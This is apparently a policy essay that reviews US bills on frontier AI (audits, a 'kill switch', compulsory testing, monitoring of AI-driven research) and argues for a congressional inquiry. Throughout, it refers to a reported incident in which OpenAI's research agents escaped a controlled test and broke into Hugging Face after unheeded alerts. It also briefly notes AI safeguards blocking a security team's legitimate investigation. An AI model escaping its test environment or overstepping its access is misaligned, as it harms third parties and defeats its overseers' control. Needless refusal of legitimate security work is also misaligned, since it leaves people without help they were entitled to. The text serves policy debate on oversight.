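| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Whitesides (D), Harrigan (R) | CAISI can request figures on automated research | Introduced in the House in August | How much AI speeds up AI research |
| Amodei's plan | None yet | The government can block training; labs wait before using a new model to build the next | An essay, not a bill | How much each new model speeds up work on its successor |

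None of the bills appears to have passed either chamber. Any that are not law when this Congress ends on January 3 will expire. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and can correct the text when they do.

Reuters' *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* (2026) also described a bipartisan bill from six House members that would require audits by firms accredited by the Commerce Department. This is almost certainly the FRONTIER Act, which has three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as H.R. 9925.

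### Compulsory audits

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require two kinds of outside review of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue over the past three years and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would also need a government-licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether its framework and safeguards were good enough, including for models it used only internally.

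In a case like GPT-5.3-Codex, the yearly auditor could say whether OpenAI had broken its cybersecurity rule, and the verifier could also say that the rule was too weak.

How much these reviews would add depends on how well voluntary access has worked. OpenAI's first set of transcripts for METR and Redwood Research contained only about 30% of the relevant activity, and Anthropic stopped METR's check of its computing power midway. Both cases support a legal right of access. But OpenAI eventually supplied most of what was missing, and serious refusals may be rare. A committee could find out how common they are by asking every lab and evaluator for a list of refused requests.

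The bill lets each company choose its own verifier. Heidy Khlaaf, the former OpenAI safety engineer, told PBS that companies should not be able to choose their auditors and that aviation, nuclear and financial audits are better models. Anthropic has proposed rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that labs can't choose a lenient one, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. METR and Redwood's investigators have acknowledged that wanting to keep labs cooperative affected some of their wording. If their drafts show that this also softened a conclusion, Congress would have a good reason to assign the verifiers.

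A finding about who knew what in late May would matter even more to the bill's rule on incidents. Developers would have to report an incident within 72 hours of having enough facts for a "reasonable belief" that it had occurred. As with New York's 72-hour rule, the deadline would depend on whose knowledge counts. If one team's knowledge were enough, OpenAI's report would have been due more than a month before its agents reached Hugging Face. The bill counts any "loss of control" as an incident, even if nobody is hurt, but doesn't define the term.

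The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, which the bill defines much as California's law does. A provisional order could last 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. Violations could cost $10 million a day.

Most of the remaining work would fall to a new under secretary of commerce. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the bill creates this post in a single line of its definitions and gives it no funding or hiring authority. The sponsors' earlier draft had authorised $100 million a year and put CAISI in charge. An inquiry that examined CAISI's record could show what such an office needs.

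The bill would also stop states from adopting or enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, auditing and incident reporting. It is unclear how much of California's and New York's laws would survive. Before voting on this, members should know whether officials have learned anything useful from California's confidential reports.

### A power to shut models down

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to stop a model, cut off its users and shut it down. After a "covered incident", the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use that ability, and could fine it up to $20 million a day for disobeying. The company would have to preserve the model and its activity data, and the department could subpoena documents and testimony.

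A shutdown power helps only if somebody knows there is something to shut down. An order on July 19, when OpenAI began investigating, would have come six days after the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face, but the alerts of June 27 and July 5 came early enough for an order to prevent the break-in.

The case for the bill therefore depends on how OpenAI's staff understood those alerts. If nobody understood them, better monitoring would have done more good than a shutdown power. If staff understood them and managers carried on, the case for letting the government overrule managers is stronger, provided the government also hears about the alerts.

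As written, the bill might not have applied to the Hugging Face breach. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing". It defines red-teaming (tests that try to make a system fail) as happening in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the exclusion ended when the agents escaped. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still taking a structured test. The bill is also aimed at technology that a company sells to others, and OpenAI was not selling its research prototype. The text is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure, so the drafters could not have checked it against the breach.

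One of the sponsors, Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, has a separate bill that addresses the lack of information. His AI Incident Reporting Act would give developers seven days to report dangerous capabilities and incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to tell Congress about the most serious ones. *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026), a commentary on the website of the other sponsor, Rep. Ted Lieu, describes both deadlines.

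### Testing and monitoring

Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. The version introduced in the Senate would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part, and it includes penalties. It covers loss of control and "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators.

Compulsory testing is more useful if the tests can detect the behaviour that later causes harm. A committee could check this by comparing any CAISI results for GPT-5.6 Sol with what Sol did in July. If CAISI tested the model and saw no warning signs, making the same tests compulsory would not have prevented the breach. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wants the NSA to test the most powerful models before release, but that rule might not have covered OpenAI's prototype,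 which the company never planned to release.

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is the most modest of the four bills. It would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop other AI systems and to test for this ability before a model is released. CAISI could also ask labs for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review. Rep. George Whitesides's office says this would add transparency to voluntary testing agreements, and mentions no penalty for refusing.

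Whether voluntary monitoring is enough depends on how much AI is speeding up research. In Scientific American, Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, said the big companies were "jumping on the ‘recursive self-improvement’ hype train", meaning AI that improves AI. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which is evidence against his view, but Anthropic redacted much of the support for that finding. If the full records show only small gains, voluntary monitoring is a low-burden precaution. If they show that research is accelerating sharply, Congress will want figures that labs are required to provide.

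### Amodei's plan

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the labs, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and control over the pace of frontier development. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

Under the proposal as Parekh (2026) describes it in the newsletter *AI*, labs would assess each frontier model when training or internal use began. A government agency, or outsiders it licensed, would test the models, and the government could block a training run as well as a release. The government would hold back models that crossed a capability threshold without matching safeguards. Parekh calls this close to a licence to train. Amodei also wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the FRONTIER Act would limit what states can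 do.

Under the speed limit, a lab would wait before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He says the company may lengthen the wait over time.

The effect of a wait can be estimated with a simple model. Suppose the new model would make research *s* times as fast as the old one does. The old model keeps working during a wait of *T* days, so the successor arrives later by:

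T × (1 − 1/s) days

If the new model makes research 1.2 times as fast, a 14-day wait delays the successor by about two days and a 90-day wait by 15. If it makes research twice as fast, the 14-day wait delays the successor by seven days and the 90-day wait by 45. The speed limit therefore has little effect unless each model greatly speeds up work on the next, and only the labs have the records to show whether it does. METR's figure can't be used for *s*, because it compares two periods rather than two models.

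A committee could also check what labs do with the extra time. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and Amodei says this helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. The company should be able to show how many were serious and how many its staff would have fixed without the delay.

### Where the companies and the administration stand

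*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all pleaded for strict limits on the day Amodei published his essay. The companies disagree about who should enforce those limits. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want shared limits on AI's capabilities, which would rise only as safeguards proved effective. Parekh notes that their essay names no government role and no means of enforcement. In June, OpenAI had proposed that CAISI test models but have no power to block their release. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that this proposal set out the limits on state law in far more detail than the methods for measuring risk. None of these proposals appears to ask Congress to investigate what the companies have already done.

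The administration and Republican leaders would rather leave safety to the labs. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) recounts that when Amodei called for a slowdown in September, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, replied that the labs needed nobody's permission. The next day House Speaker Mike Johnson said on television that the companies were responsible for making AI safe. *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, treats the president's veto as the main constraint on new bills. Because of that veto, an inquiry's evidence would have to persuade Trump or a large number of Republicans, not just the Democrats who already support these bills.

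### Objections to any inquiry

Some supporters of regulation think Congress already knows enough. The labs have admitted the breaches, published long reports about them and asked for rules. The commentary on Lieu's website argues for acting now. LawAI, a legal research group, also wants legislation as soon as possible, but its concern is that officials have restricted a company's models without due process, under laws that were not written for frontier AI.

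Opponents of an inquiry are right about the simplest measures, because Congress could require labs to report incidents and keep their logs without learning anything more. It is harder to decide who should choose an auditor or when a shutdown order should apply, and mistakes there could make a law useless. The Kill Switch Act, for example, became famous because of the Hugging Face breach but might not have covered it.

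A related worry is that an inquiry would delay legislation. If it starts in early 2027, it may not report until the second half of 2028, and until then opponents of a bill could tell colleagues to wait for the findings. Representative Scott Peters said the window to get AI policy right was closing (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). In August, Lieu wanted his bill passed within the year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

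But the bills have made little progress even without an inquiry. Obernolte and Trahan released a 269-page draft in June, and the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Obernolte and Trahan followed in July with the narrower FRONTIER Act, which has apparently not left committee. Trahan asked for hearings and a vote on the bill in the same post, so she, at least, sees no conflict between them. A committee can reduce the risk of delay by saying at the start which bills should not wait for the inquiry and by publishing its findings on incident reporting first. Some risk remains, because the same members and staff would often have to work on both the inquiry and the bills.

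Others would leave the work to federal agencies, which already have some of the necessary expertise and powers. A permanent agency would also be ready for the next incident, while a committee has to start again each time.

For now, though, no agency has both the technical staff and the legal power to investigate a lab's internal work. The agencies' own conduct is also in question. In an August letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff, five senators also asked how a company can contest a decision to restrict its model. An agency is badly placed to judge its own conduct, but Congress can question both officials and labs. The objection is still a good argument against using congressional inquiries as a permanent substitute for a regulator. If Congress wants an agency to investigate future incidents, an inquiry could show what powers that agency would need.

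### Objections to a badly designed inquiry

The complaint that hearings are theatre is often fair, since a clip of an angry question can reach far more people than the final report. The temptation to perform is strong now. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reports that lawmakers and the White House increasingly see AI's leaders as a political liability. The risk of theatre is a good reason to question chief executives last, but it does not justify failing to collect the documents.

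Public answers could also help attackers or Chinese competitors. If a careless committee revealed how a successful training method works, a rival lab could save months. But most of the important questions are about management, such as who read an alert on June 27 or why OpenAI restarted its tests, and a Chinese lab would gain very little from the answers.

Some people who bring up competition with China are actually worried that American labs will slow down. An inquiry can't order them to, although a law that followed it might. The five senators argued that secrecy also puts American companies at a competitive disadvantage, because customers who can't predict when Washington will restrict an American model may switch to a Chinese one. They noted that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate the July breach because American models' safeguards got in the way. An inquiry could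 establish how often this happens to security teams and what would fix it.

Another objection is that scrutiny protects the largest companies. They can afford auditors and lawyers, can withstand waiting periods, and supply most of the expert witnesses, so the rules may suit them. VandeHei and Allen report that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", in which an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. In October Sacks had attacked a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his warning that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

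The charge is serious because Anthropic would benefit from rules that it can meet and smaller rivals can't. Amodei's earlier essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) acknowledged that his company's support for regulation had brought accusations of capture, but a company's good intentions don't show that the charge is wrong. The charge is weaker against the FRONTIER Act, which reserves its heaviest duties for companies with billions of dollars in revenue and lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them.

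The concern about regulatory capture is mainly an objection to particular laws, and an inquiry is one of the few ways to test it. A committee could request Anthropic's internal analyses of how its proposals would affect competitors, and any draft bills it has sent to congressional offices. It should ask OpenAI for the same material on its June proposal, and take evidence from start-ups and from academics without ties to the labs. It should keep its requests to small companies short, since answering a subpoena is expensive too.

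Finally, Republicans have reason to fear that a Democratic majority will look for someone to blame. Casar already referred to the companies' culpability in his August letters to them, and in September he and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) called the bill one of the most radical interventions ever proposed in American legislation. A company could plausibly say that Casar had made up his mind before hearing the evidence.

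But concern about the labs is bipartisan. Hawley opened the only formal congressional investigation of the breach, and each of the four bills in the table has sponsors from both parties. The chair could build on this by giving Republicans their own investigators, equal access to the records and a say in which witnesses to call. If they still reject the findings, the committee should publish as much of the evidence as it safely can, so that people who distrust the majority can check its conclusions.
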